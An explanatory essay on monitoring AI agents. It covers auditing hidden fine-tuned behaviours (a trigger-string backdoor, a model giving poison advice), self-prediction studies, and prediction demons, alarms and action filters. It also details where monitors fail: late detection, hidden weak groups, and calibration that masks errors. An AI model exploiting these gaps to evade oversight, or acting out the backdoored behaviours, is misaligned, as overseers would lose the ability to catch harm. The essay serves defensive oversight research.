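In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) looked for behaviours that a model shows only under certain conditions. They used seven versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a different behaviour acquired through fine-tuning. One answered in French whenever the prompt contained a particular rare string. Another, which had learned to add poison to fish recipes, also gave harmful advice on other subjects when the prompt mentioned the sea.

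They first compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on ordinary prompts. The average difference is a direction that represents what the model learned. They then train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" A second part of the training keeps the model describing the behaviour in English instead of carrying it out.

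The researchers asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. Averaged over the seven models and a control with no hidden behaviour, the new adapter's success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier adapter trained on many other models. However, 29% of all its answers described a distinctive but wrong behaviour, compared with 59% for the earlier adapter. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't tell from the wording which answers are right.

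In the French-speaking model, the reports depended on what the model had learned and not only on its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate adapter for each of five fine-tuning stages. The success rate was at most 0.08 at the two early stages, when the model had learned little or none of the behaviour, and above 0.5 once it reliably answered in French. Someone who had only read the training data would have given the same answer at every stage.

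This is good evidence that such reports can contain information about a particular model. But the auditor needs the model's weights and fine-tuning data, and has to find the relevant direction before training the adapter. The method is more like a probe that outputs sentences than like asking a model what it would do.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models had to predict. Binder and colleagues asked them to predict a single short response to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked them to predict rates over many situations. To compare the two, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models as Binder's group had, on 30,000 examples each. Llama's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

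Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. When a model is about to answer a prompt, its activations contain information about the answer, and training can teach it to report that information. But a rate over hundreds of situations depends on how the model would respond to each one, and its activations while it reads one question need not contain that rate. Binder and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their models could not beat a simple guess when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of their own response. Both depend on many words that the model has not yet produced.

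Before Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour, the models were about as accurate as a predictor that always gave the most common answer. An overseer who questions an ordinary deployed model should not expect the accuracy of a specially trained one.

A model's advantage in predicting itself can disappear, depending on which outsider it is compared with. When Binder and colleagues tested predictions of whether Llama would give in to pressure from a user, Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Each model also learned to predict the other, and did so as well as the other predicted itself.

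The form of the question also affects the score. When Blandfort and Pawar gave only descriptions, asking a model for a rate produced a correlation of 0.04, while asking which of two situations was more likely to produce a given behaviour raised it to 0.22. A comparison prevents the model from answering "never" to everything, but the improvement alone doesn't demonstrate self-knowledge.

### Using a verbal forecast

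An overseer can use verbal forecasts to decide what to test first. Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations and enough money to test 50. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.28 with the true rates of misbehaviour, and both roughly follow a bell curve, testing the 50 situations with the highest forecasts would find about 7 of the 50 worst, compared with two or three if the situations were chosen at random. The forecasts are useful, but testing only the highest would still miss most of the worst situations, so the overseer should also test some with low forecasts.

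For this purpose, asking about AI agents in general, or asking for comparisons, is better than asking what the agent itself would do. A model's explanation of its own behaviour can also suggest a test. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, the model Gemma usually misstated the range of a random-number function. An automated investigator suspected that the input names, "max" and "min", were misleading Gemma. With neutral names, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26. A complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars, so when the situation is easy to recreate, an overseer can run the test instead of relying on a forecast.

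Verbal forecasts are also a poor substitute for a monitor that follows a run. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about their chances of success. Many did not correct this after seeing their own successes and failures, though Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were exceptions. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that judged a finished solution were less well calibrated than agents that made a forecast before starting.

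If an overseer already has a record of the agent's behaviour, a separate predictor can use it. In Blandfort and Pawar's test, a model that read another model's record predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did.

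## Checking whether the predictions can be trusted

A separate predictor avoids the flattering answers that models tend to give about themselves, but it can still be wrong. To measure its error, an overseer first has to choose what to compare its predictions with. There are three common choices, and the same prediction can look excellent when compared with one and poor when compared with another.

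### Three kinds of error

The *TD error* is the gap that TD learning corrects at each step, so an overseer can calculate it almost immediately. The *return error* is the difference between a prediction and the total that actually accumulated, so the overseer has to wait until the count ends to calculate it. The *value error* is the difference between a prediction and the true expected total. The overseer most wants to know the value error, but can almost never observe it outside a simulator, because each moment in a log has only one outcome.

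Suppose the server agent runs large and small jobs equally often, and each job lasts 100 steps. One large job in five breaches the memory limit on its last step, and small jobs never breach it. A demon predicts the chance that the current job will end in a breach, but its only input indicates that a job is running. It has to make the same prediction for both kinds of job, and it learns to predict 0.1.

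On 99 steps out of 100, nothing happens and the prediction stays the same, so the TD error is 0. On the last step, the error is 0.9 after a breach and −0.1 otherwise, which averages to 0. Yet the prediction is wrong at every step, because the true chance is 0.2 for a large job and 0 for a small one.

| Measure | This demon | A perfect demon |
|---|---|---|
| Average TD error | 0 | 0 |
| Root mean square TD error | 0.030 | 0.028 |
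| Root mean square return error | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Root mean square value error | 0.10 | 0 |

The return error is nearly the same for both demons because most of it comes from chance. On average, the squared return error is the squared value error plus the variance of the return, which here is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09. An overseer who knew only the root-mean-square return error, 0.30, could not tell how much of it a better demon would remove.

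Small TD errors can also add up. If the weights stay fixed and there is no discount, the return error is the sum of all the TD errors until the count ends. A TD error of 0.005 in the same direction at each of 100 steps therefore makes the first prediction wrong by 0.5.

### A procedure for the audit

A reasonable audit has six steps. The first five come before anyone relies on the forecasts, and the last continues as long as the bank runs.

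1. Read a sample of logged events and check that each cumulant and stopping condition matches the worry behind the question.
2. Set aside whole runs for testing. Neighbouring steps of a run are nearly identical, so a demon that has trained on some of them has almost seen the rest.
3. For questions about another policy, have the agent follow that policy from a range of starting points.
4. Compare each demon with two trivial predictors, one that always gives the average outcome and one that repeats the latest reading.
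5. Plant known faults, such as a frozen sensor in a copy of the log, and check that the monitoring measures react.
6. During use, track each demon's errors, score its forecasts as outcomes arrive, and repeat the earlier steps whenever the developer changes the agent.

### Runs that follow the target policy

The five-second test drives on the Critterbot are an example of the third step. In the version described in Adam White's thesis, the robot tested each of 749 predictions 400 times over 6.7 hours, with learning switched off during the tests. White divided each prediction's mean squared return error by the variance of the outcomes, so always predicting the average outcome scores 1. By the end, the median prediction explained 40% of the variance. An average over a whole bank can hide a weak group. Here, predictions about external sensors, such as light and infrared distance, explained 52%,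 while those about internal ones, such as motor readings and acceleration, explained only 24%.

The closer the discount γ is to 1, the longer a test has to last. A signal T steps ahead is weighted by γᵀ, and White wanted tests to run until this weight fell to about 0.00001. That takes about 50 steps for a discount of 0.8, 22 seconds of driving for 0.95, and about 90 seconds for a prediction about the next eight seconds.

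Test results also depend on where the tests start. If most tests begin near a wall but the robot learned mainly in open space, a demon may appear to have learned nothing. An overseer should start tests in the kinds of situations where they expect to use the forecast.

### Calibration tables

For the probability of an event, a *calibration table* groups forecasts by size and compares each group with how often the event happened. Suppose an overseer takes one forecast from each of 1,000 runs, since several forecasts from the same run would not be independent:

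| Average forecast in the group | Runs | Breaches expected | Breaches observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 21 |

Chance could easily explain the first two rows. In the third, the standard deviation is about 2.8 breaches, so an excess of 11 is nearly four standard deviations. The demon underestimates the risk where it is highest. Averaging over all 1,000 runs would partly hide this.

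A demon can be well calibrated without distinguishing between situations. The demon that couldn't distinguish large jobs from small ones would be perfectly calibrated, because it always forecasts 0.1 and a tenth of the jobs end in a breach. To expose the problem, the overseer has to split the table by something missing from the demon's inputs, such as job size. The two halves would then have breach rates of 20% and 0%.

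### A running measure of learning

Test drives take up working time, and some policies are too dangerous to try. White therefore proposed a measure that uses only the ordinary stream of data, the *Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate* (RUPEE). At each step, the program updates two lists of numbers, ĥ and m, with one entry per feature:

ĥ ← ĥ + α_h [δe − (ĥᵀx)x]

m ← (1 − β)m + βδe

RUPEE = √|ĥᵀm|

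Here δ is the TD error, x is the list of current features, and e is a fading record of recent features, which off-policy learning also weights by the importance ratios. The product ĥᵀx multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The step size α_h controls how fast ĥ changes. The averaging rate β comes from a constant β₀:

τ ← (1 − β₀)τ + β₀, and β = β₀/τ

With τ starting at 0, m begins as an ordinary average and gradually becomes one that favours recent steps.

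The list ĥ learns to predict the TD error from the features, and m records how the TD error and the features have recently been correlated. If TD errors are usually positive when a certain feature is on, RUPEE is high, and the demon can still improve by raising that feature's weight. If RUPEE is close to 0, the demon has learned about as much as it can from its features and data.

White points out that RUPEE can be zero while predictions are badly wrong, either because the features can't represent the right answer or because the agent never visits the situations where the errors occur. The example with two kinds of job has the first problem. RUPEE would settle near 0 there because no change to the demon's single weight would remove the remaining errors.

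To test RUPEE on robot data, White replayed a log through 245 demons and reversed the sign of every weight halfway through. RUPEE and the return error measured on test drives both jumped, then fell in similarly shaped curves, but their scales differed. An overseer can therefore use RUPEE to notice that a demon's predictions have suddenly become worse, but not to estimate how far off a prediction might be.

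### How much outcomes vary

To judge whether a surprising outcome counts against a demon, an overseer needs to know how much outcomes vary when the demon is right. If the predictions are exact, the variance of the return follows a recursion of its own:

Var(s) = E[ δ² + γ(S′)² Var(S′) ]

This has the form of a general value function with the squared TD error as its cumulant and γ² as its continuation function, so a second demon can learn it.

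For the server agent, the expected times to the end of a run are 85 steps from Routine and 65 from Near-limit. The recursion gives standard deviations of about 83 and 81 steps. A run that lasts 140 steps from Near-limit is therefore no evidence against a forecast of 65. Even the average of 100 such runs would typically miss the true mean by about 8 steps.

Sherstan (2020), in *Representation and General Value Functions*, presents an algorithm that learns the variance of the return directly. He also warns that variance doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from too little data, a poor model or real randomness. Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, suggest learning several measures of confidence side by side, each as a general value function. They illustrate this with a robot that predicts the colours of walls in a three-by-three grid. The robot moves mostly up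 and to the left, so it gets plenty of practice predicting both walls in the upper-left corner. Its expected error there is low for the left wall but high for the upper one, whose colour keeps changing. In the corners it has rarely visited, the low number of visits is a reason to distrust its predictions.

A demon newly added to the bank will also look uncertain. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* points out that certainty alone can't distinguish a new prediction from a genuinely poor one, so it helps to measure learning progress as well. If RUPEE is still falling, the demon may need more time.

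### Errors larger than usual

A demon that has worked well for weeks can fail because something in the world has changed. White's *unexpected demon error* (UDE) compares a demon's recent TD errors with their usual spread:

UDE = | avg(δ) / (√var(δ) + ε) |

The numerator is a moving average of recent errors, the variance covers the demon's whole history, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The division lets an overseer compare demons that predict volts with demons that predict seconds.

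Suppose a demon's TD errors normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the moving average gives each new error a weight of 0.01. A single error of 5 shifts the average by only 0.05, less than its ordinary fluctuation of about 0.07. If every error instead rises by 1, the average reaches 0.63 after 100 steps, unless the demon has relearned by then.

This averaging can also reveal some slow drifts. If the agent sends 0.1 megabytes more out of the network at every step and a learning demon stays only 10 megabytes behind, no single error stands out from the normal variation of 20 megabytes. But if that variation is independent from step to step, the same moving average would stay near 10 megabytes, fluctuating by only about 1.4. The overseer would know that something keeps rising, but not how far it has risen, because the average stays near 10 however long the drift lasts.

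White calculated UDE for the Critterbot's eight-second light forecast in the nexting experiment. When the robot stalled beside the lamp, UDE rose sharply, then declined as the demon adapted to the constant light.

In a live test, White gave a small wheeled robot two demons. One predicted how many steps it could drive forward before bumping into something, and the other predicted its battery current if it rotated on the spot. After several minutes of learning, he paused the robot and put a five-pound weight on it. UDE rose sharply for the battery demon but hardly at all for the bump demon, which gives some indication of what had changed.

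White designed this experiment to demonstrate a simple form of curiosity, not to warn an overseer. The robot responded to the high UDE by rotating until the value fell below 0.2, a threshold he had found by trial and error. The value fell because the demon had adapted to the weight, which was still there. An overseer should therefore record peaks in UDE and not assume the problem is over when UDE returns to normal.

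### Learning rates as fault signals

A demon's step sizes can also help reveal faults. A method called TIDBD gives each feature its own step size and adjusts it during learning. The step size grows when the feature's recent updates have mostly gone in the same direction, because one larger update would have been more efficient, and shrinks when the updates keep cancelling out. A sensor that begins to produce pure noise should therefore lose influence over the predictions.

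Günther, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta…*, tested this on a prosthetic arm with 108 sensors. They used one demon per sensor, each predicting about 2.65 seconds ahead. When some sensors froze or produced only noise, the step sizes formed patterns characteristic of these failures. With working sensors, the method also predicted about as well as ordinary TD learning with a carefully hand-tuned step size, which would save a lot of manual tuning in a bank with thousands of demons. Before using the patterns as an alarm, an overseer would need to know how often ordinary changes in the agent's work also produce them.

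### Accurate but useless

A prediction can have a low error and still be useless as a warning. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) describe a thought experiment in *What's a good prediction?* in which a signal switches on and off and two predictors estimate its discounted sum. The first repeats the signal's last value. The second is imprecise, but it rises before the signal does and falls before the signal stops. The first has the lower return error.

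For example, suppose a bump sensor is on for 50 steps and off for 50, over and over, and the question is whether it will be on two steps from now. A predictor that repeats the current reading is wrong on only 4 steps in 100, so its mean squared error is 0.04. A predictor that anticipates every change but is off by 0.25 at each step has a higher error, 0.0625, even though the first predictor never gives any warning of a bump.

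Kearney and colleagues then built an example in the video game Minecraft, in which an agent in a square pen predicts whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One demon gets features from 100 randomly chosen pixels of the agent's view. Another gets a single input that is always 1, so it can only track the touch signal after it changes. Over 250,000 steps, the second demon accumulated less RUPEE than the first.

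The difference mattered when other demons used these outputs as their cumulants to predict whether the agent would be able to touch a wall after turning left or right. The demons that relied on the pixel-based prediction were close to the truth. Those that relied on the other prediction predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and a wall on the left while it was turning away from one. Their RUPEE was only slightly higher, so it gave little sign of how wrong they were.

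The researchers propose looking at how a demon learns as well as its errors. They prefer features with a large weight w and a small, settled step size α, and score each feature by |w|/α. Step sizes alone separated the good and bad demons for left and right turns, but not the two original touch demons. The combined score separated both pairs. The evidence comes from one very simple world and an extreme comparison. A feature can also have a large, stable weight because of a coincidence in the training data. Kearney (2023), in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, argues more broadly for choosing predictions by how much they help with decisions, as well as by accuracy.

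The forecast is meant to give warning, so an overseer can test it more directly by scoring it only at moments when the event has not yet begun. They can then compare its score with that of a predictor that repeats the latest reading. On the bump sensor, that predictor would miss the start of every bump.

### Predictions and justified belief

This problem is relevant to whether accurate predictions count as knowledge. Many philosophers have analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, set belief aside and ask what truth and justification would mean for a general value function. They take a prediction to be true to the extent that it matches the observed return. A prediction might then count as justified if it is reliably accurate.

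Kearney and Pilarski argue that reliability isn't enough, using an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through a district full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the one real barn, and believes it is a barn. The belief is true, but seemingly by luck. How reliable the driver is depends on whether we count only this barn, the whole district or the whole country. A demon's reliability likewise depends on which states we count, and Kearney and Pilarski hold that no fact about the world determines which set is right. They also show two forecasts of a robotic arm's elbow angle about 2.5 seconds ahead, and the one with the lower error merely follows the angle.

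Defenders of the predictive knowledge view can reply that the question functions already define a right answer, the true expectation in each state, and that a forecast that only follows the signal misses it just before the signal changes. By this argument, the examples show that average error is a poor way to rank imperfect predictions, but they don't show that knowledge requires more than accuracy. RUPEE, the measure that failed in Minecraft, doesn't measure accuracy. Justification might itself consist of predictions, such as the forecasts Sherstan's demons make of other demons' errors, but those would need checking too.

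The reply is more convincing as philosophy than as practical advice. Every demon in a real bank is imperfect, so someone still has to decide which states matter most, and the question functions don't specify this. An overseer can decide based on what the predictions are for, giving the most weight to states where there is still time to act.

### When the event almost never happens

The predictions an overseer cares about most are often the hardest to check. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in a serious breach. A demon that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.0001. A far better demon might give a probability of 0.1 to each of ten runs, including the one with the breach, and 0 to the rest. Its mean squared error is hardly different, at 0.00009. A calibration table doesn't help much either, because one breach is too few to show whether the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.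 TD learning can reduce the data needed to learn such a forecast, but it doesn't provide more outcomes to check the forecast against.

If n independent runs contain no breach, an overseer can still conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a breach per run is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs rule out a breach rate above roughly 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. The bound applies only to runs like those in the sample, so the overseer must restart the count after a major change to the agent. It also doesn't show whether the demon can identify the dangerous runs.

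Predictions of events that lead up to a breach are easier to check when those events are more common than breaches. For the server agent, the overseer can make a calibration table for the chance of entering Near-limit within ten steps, since this happens often. If a breach takes several stages, the overseer can make a table for each one. Multiplying the stage probabilities to get the chance of a breach is valid only if how a run reached a stage doesn't affect what follows. The overseer can test this by comparing runs that reached the same stage by different routes.

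For the last stage, the overseer usually has to set up tests deliberately. In a sandbox, they can start copies of the agent with memory almost full, or lower the limit so that breaches become common, and compare the forecasts with what happens. They can also test the monitor by planting faults, as White did when he put a load on the robot and reversed the demons' weights. If the monitor detects all 20 planted faults in a test, its detection rate for faults of that kind is at least 86% with 95% confidence.

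The two approaches can be combined. Suppose 1,500 ordinary runs never come close to the memory limit, and 50 staged runs that start close to it all end without a breach. The chance of getting close is then below 0.2%, and the chance of a breach from there is below 5.8%, each with 95% confidence. Multiplying these bounds gives a chance of a breach below about 1.2 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. Reaching the same bound with ordinary runs alone would take nearly 20,000 runs without a breach. The calculation assumes that the staged runs resemble real ones and that every breach comes after a period close to the limit. A single job that requests far too much memory at once could cause a breach without such a period, and these 1,550 runs would not have revealed that.

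## Turning predictions into warnings and blocked actions

For a forecast to have any effect, someone has to decide what the monitor should do when the forecast gets high. It could log a note, message a person, pause the agent, or block an action. The right choice depends partly on how often the alarm will be false, and most alarms about rare events are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an overseer divides an agent's work into short windows, and one window in 1,000 comes just before a breach. A detector raises an alarm in 90% of those windows and in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 windows, the overseer can expect:

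| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A breach follows | 90 | 10 |
| No breach follows | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a breach from 0.1% to 8%. That easily justifies a quick look but may not justify shutting the agent down. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

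A second, slower and more expensive test can increase the share of alarms that are right. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, 81 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 62% are now right. However, nine more breaches are missed. This calculation also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same log and miss the same things, the second test helps much less.

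False alarms become more frequent as questions are added to the bank. If a bank has 100 independent questions, each with a false alarm in 1% of quiet windows, at least one gives a false alarm in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of quiet windows. Real questions are rarely independent. Forecasts about memory, for example, tend to rise together, which lowers the combined rate. An overseer can measure the combined rate by running the whole bank on quiet logs and counting the windows with any alarm.

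One remedy is to make each question stricter. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% per question brings the rate for the whole bank down to about 1%, but each question then misses more real events. The allowed false alarms also don't have to be divided equally among the questions, so a question about deleted backups could get a larger share than one about slow replies.

Another remedy is to act only when several questions raise an alarm at once. With the same 100 independent questions, five or more false alarms coincide in 0.3% of quiet windows. This rule suits failures that disturb many signals, such as a broken sensor. It works poorly for misconduct that only one question covers, because a single alarm is never enough to trigger action.

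### Setting thresholds by cost

Both remedies turn each forecast into a yes or no before combining them, which throws information away. If the forecasts are calibrated probabilities, an overseer can compare costs instead. A response is worth making when

p × a × L > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, a is the share of that loss the response would prevent, and C is the cost of responding.

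Suppose a breach costs 500 minutes of staff time, and the overseer has three possible responses:

| Response | Cost in minutes | Share of loss prevented | Worth making above | Best choice between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a copy of the files | 1 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.06 |
| Ask a person to look | 10 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.06 and 0.16 |
| Pause the agent | 50 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.16 and 1 |

The last two columns differ because a response can be better than doing nothing but worse than a response that takes less time. At a probability of 0.05, asking a person takes 10 minutes and saves 12.5 on average, a net gain of 2.5 minutes. Saving a copy takes 1 minute and saves 5 on average, a net gain of 4 minutes.

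A monitor can add expected losses across questions, whether or not the events are independent, as long as it counts no damage twice. If three equally damaging breaches each have a probability of 0.03, none alone justifies more than copying the files. Together, they have the same expected loss as one such breach with a probability of 0.09. That is enough to justify asking a person to check, if one person can check for all three at once.

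The thresholds also have to match the horizon. For the server agent, the chance of a breach within 100 steps was 0.35 in Routine and 0.38 in Near-limit. According to the table, the overseer should pause the agent in both states, so the agent would never get any work done. Within two steps, the chances were 0.005 and 0.12, so the overseer does nothing in Routine, where there is still time to wait for a later forecast, and asks a person in Near-limit.

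But asking a person may take too long. Of the 0.12 probability of a breach, 0.10 falls on the next step, so if an answer takes one step to arrive, it will be too late for five sixths of those breaches. The share of loss that a response prevents therefore depends on the *lead time*, the interval between the warning and the event.

### Detecting a failure is not the same as warning of one

Standard scores for a detector often ignore lead time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can hide, using a simple failure in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until its 4,096-token limit. The failure has a clear *onset*, the first token of the first loop. Another language model marked the onsets, and people checked those in the test data.

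They trained linear probes on the activations of three small open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral. They made the training labels positive from 256 tokens before the repetition began, so that the probes would respond before it was visible. They then set each probe's alarm threshold on separate data, so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise any alarm, and kept it fixed for the test.

The study scores alarms relative to the onset. The *detection rate* is the share of failing responses that raise an alarm at any time, and the *early-warning rate* is the share of those responses whose first alarm comes before the onset. The *lead* is the median distance from the first alarm to the onset. *Warning coverage* is the share of tokens the probe flags among the last 256 before the onset.

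| Model | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Early-warning rate of random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 137 tokens before the loop |
| Mistral | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 108 tokens after it began |

On Mistral, the probe detected nearly every loop, but about three quarters of its first alarms came too late to prevent the loop. The share of tokens it flagged was no higher just before a loop than earlier in the response. The signs of a coming loop may be weak or absent in that model.

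AUROC, the ranking score used for the failure predictors earlier, does not show this difference. All three probes scored above 0.99, but so did a rule that raises an alarm only on the 4,096th token, when the loop has already used up all the space. For Apertus, the probe with the highest AUROC had less than a third of the warning coverage of another candidate.

Even the good results depend on the false-alarm limit. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models, by 38 tokens on Apertus, 250 on Llama and 300 on Mistral. An overseer who tightens the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore end up with a system that detects the onset after it happens instead of warning of it beforehand.

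Loops are also rare enough that most of the probe's alarms would be false. About 3.2% of Apertus's test responses fell into a loop. Among 1,000 responses, the probe would raise about 32 correct alarms, 21 of them early, and 54 false ones, so roughly one alarm in four would be a true early warning.

De Negri and colleagues tried several ways to get earlier alarms. Requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row allowed a lower threshold without more false alarms, but the first alarm did not come earlier. Adding small trainable weights to the layers below the probe more than doubled warning coverage, yet on Apertus the early-warning rate rose only from 0.66 to 0.70. Many of the new flags fell in responses that already had an early one. Simple rules that measure repetition or the model's confidence gave early warnings only slightly more often than random alarms did.

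On programming and medical questions from sources the probes had not been trained on, the thresholds kept false alarms below 1%, but the early-warning rate fell to 0.20 for Llama and 0.12 for Mistral. Some of the signal may simply reflect response length, since loops on Apertus and Llama usually began after a healthy response would have ended.

If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a lead of 172 tokens gives less than three and a half seconds to respond. That is enough time for a program to stop the text, but not for a person to read the alarm and decide what to do.

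Measuring how far ahead of an agent's misconduct a warning comes requires first deciding where the misconduct begins. De Negri and colleagues point out that PrefixGuard, the transcript monitor described earlier, measures lead time back from the end of the run. An alarm ten steps before the end may still come after the mistake that ruined the run.

A similar problem appears in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.47, no better than chance, on those made before doctors and nurses had begun to act on a suspicion. The model may have scored well partly by picking up on their treatment. In the same way, a monitor that can see a user typing "wait, stop" could score well at predicting interventions.

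### A fixed response to a learned prediction

The simplest way to connect a forecast to an action is *Pavlovian control*, in which the system learns the prediction but a person fixes the response in advance. The name comes from Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which learned that a bell meant food and began to salivate before the food arrived. They learned when to respond, but the response itself stayed the same.

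This division lets overseers review a rule like "pause if the two-step breach forecast exceeds 0.16" before anyone uses it, and the rule doesn't change as the demon learns. The threshold depends on the prediction's timescale and accuracy, and on how much notice the response needs.

A response that is a message to another decision-maker is called *Pavlovian signalling*. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) tested it in a version of the windy world described earlier, where an agent gathers heat and loses it if a gust catches it in the open. One learner, the co-agent, could detect only whether the wind was blowing. It learned to predict the next gust and sent a second learner one bit, 1 for danger and 0 otherwise. The second learner could detect its own position and decided where to move, but it had no built-in interpretation of the bit.

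The co-agent used one of two general value functions. The countdown function predicted the number of steps until the wind came, and the bit switched to 1 when the prediction fell to 3, because the partner needed three steps to reach safety. The accumulation function predicted the discounted amount of future wind, with a discount of 0.9, and the bit switched to 1 when the prediction rose above 2.05.

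In the main version of the task, agents without a co-agent earned no reward. With one, most pairs learned to gather heat and escape in time, some even when the interval between gusts varied. When the interval was fixed, the predictions settled within about 500 steps.

Both predictions began at 0, which caused opposite errors at the start. A countdown of 0 means that the wind is due now, so the co-agent signalled danger constantly for roughly the first 100 steps. An accumulation of 0 means that no wind is coming, so with that prediction it gave no warnings at first. An overseer who adds a new demon to a bank can choose which of these errors it starts with, and for a serious hazard false alarms are usually better than missed warnings.

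A partner's success does not prove that the forecast was good. Pilarski and colleagues gave one co-agent a constant input, so it could only track the wind after the fact. Its accumulation prediction fell as a gust approached, when it should have risen. But with a suitable learning rate, the prediction happened to cross the threshold at useful moments, and the co-agent's partner did about as well as partners given real forecasts.

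A correct warning can also make an agent perform worse. In an easier version of the task, the best plan was to stand by the fire and ignore the wind. When the wind was regular, agents with a perfect warning signal did worse than agents with none, apparently because they first had to learn to ignore the signal.

### Giving the warning to a person

In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) replaced the learning partner with a person wearing a headset. The pandemic prevented them from recruiting volunteers, so the only participant was a member of the research team. He did 90 five-minute trials. A four-second gust came roughly every 20 seconds, and distracting sounds made it hard to keep count. When a demon's prediction of the wind exceeded a threshold, the controller in his right hand vibrated.

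The demons started every trial untrained, so he had to decide how much to rely on a predictor that was still improving. He needed 0.89 seconds to walk out of danger, not counting his reaction time. When gusts came at fixed intervals, a demon that divided time coarsely near the gust gave useful warnings after the second gust. One with finer divisions eventually became more accurate but did not give reliably useful warnings until about the sixth or seventh gust.

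The wind hit him significantly less often with either demon than with none when the intervals were fixed, but only the coarse demon made a significant difference when they were random. Neither demon significantly increased his score. He nearly always waited for the coarse demon's vibration before leaving, but with the finer one he often left earlier, relying on his own count.

Brenneis and colleagues suggest that people may come to trust a predictor because it is useful early, even if another becomes more accurate later. The participant also took risks because he trusted the warnings. He sometimes felt one and stayed to finish collecting heat before the gust came. He collected a point between a warning and a gust 14 times, 13 of them with the coarse demon, although its longer warnings also gave him more opportunity to do so. A single participant, who was an expert and helped run the study,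 can't show how other people would behave, but the result suggests measuring what people do after a warning as well as whether the warning was right.

*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* reviews research on artificial limbs that provides some further evidence about showing predictions to people. It reports that users consistently distrusted limbs that acted on predictions hidden from the user. When the system displayed the raw predictions, users could understand them and use them to make good decisions. In another experiment, a robotic third arm turned its predictions of motor torque, a sign of an impact, into vibrations on the user's own arm, and the user positioned the robotic arm more precisely.

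These users were controlling the machine moment by moment and could feel whether a prediction was right. An overseer who glances at a dashboard once an hour gets far less feedback and might trust a forecast more than its accuracy justifies, so it would help to display each forecast's past record next to it.

The required lead time also depends on who receives the warning. In *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023) had a robot arm move back and forth between two walls. A demon predicted contact from the arm's position and speed, and a prediction above a threshold triggered a warning. In some trials, an automatic controller received the warning and reversed the arm. In others, one person steered with a thumb-stick, facing away from the arm and wearing headphones, so the warning sound was the only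 guide.

Parker and colleagues divided the arm's range into 32 positions and tried basing warnings on the prediction for a position further ahead. Looking two positions ahead was enough for the automatic controller to avoid the walls, but the person still hit them because the sound started late and reacting to it took time. Looking four positions ahead reduced this to a single contact in one trial of 50 back-and-forth movements. Another difficulty was that successful warnings made the demon unlearn its predictions about the walls.

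### Blocking actions with a safety critic

A warning leaves the decision to somebody else, while an *action filter* checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that looks too dangerous. The filter needs a separate risk estimate for every available action, which the safety critics mentioned earlier provide.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic as the discounted event count described earlier, with the first action fixed:

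Q(s, a) = E[ γᵀ ]

where T is the number of steps until the first unsafe state, and γᵀ counts as 0 if none ever comes. A threshold ε (epsilon) sets how much estimated risk is acceptable.

At each step, the filter samples several actions from the agent's policy and discards those whose estimated risk is above ε. It then chooses among the rest, favouring those the policy is more likely to take. If none remain, it uses the action with the lowest estimated risk.

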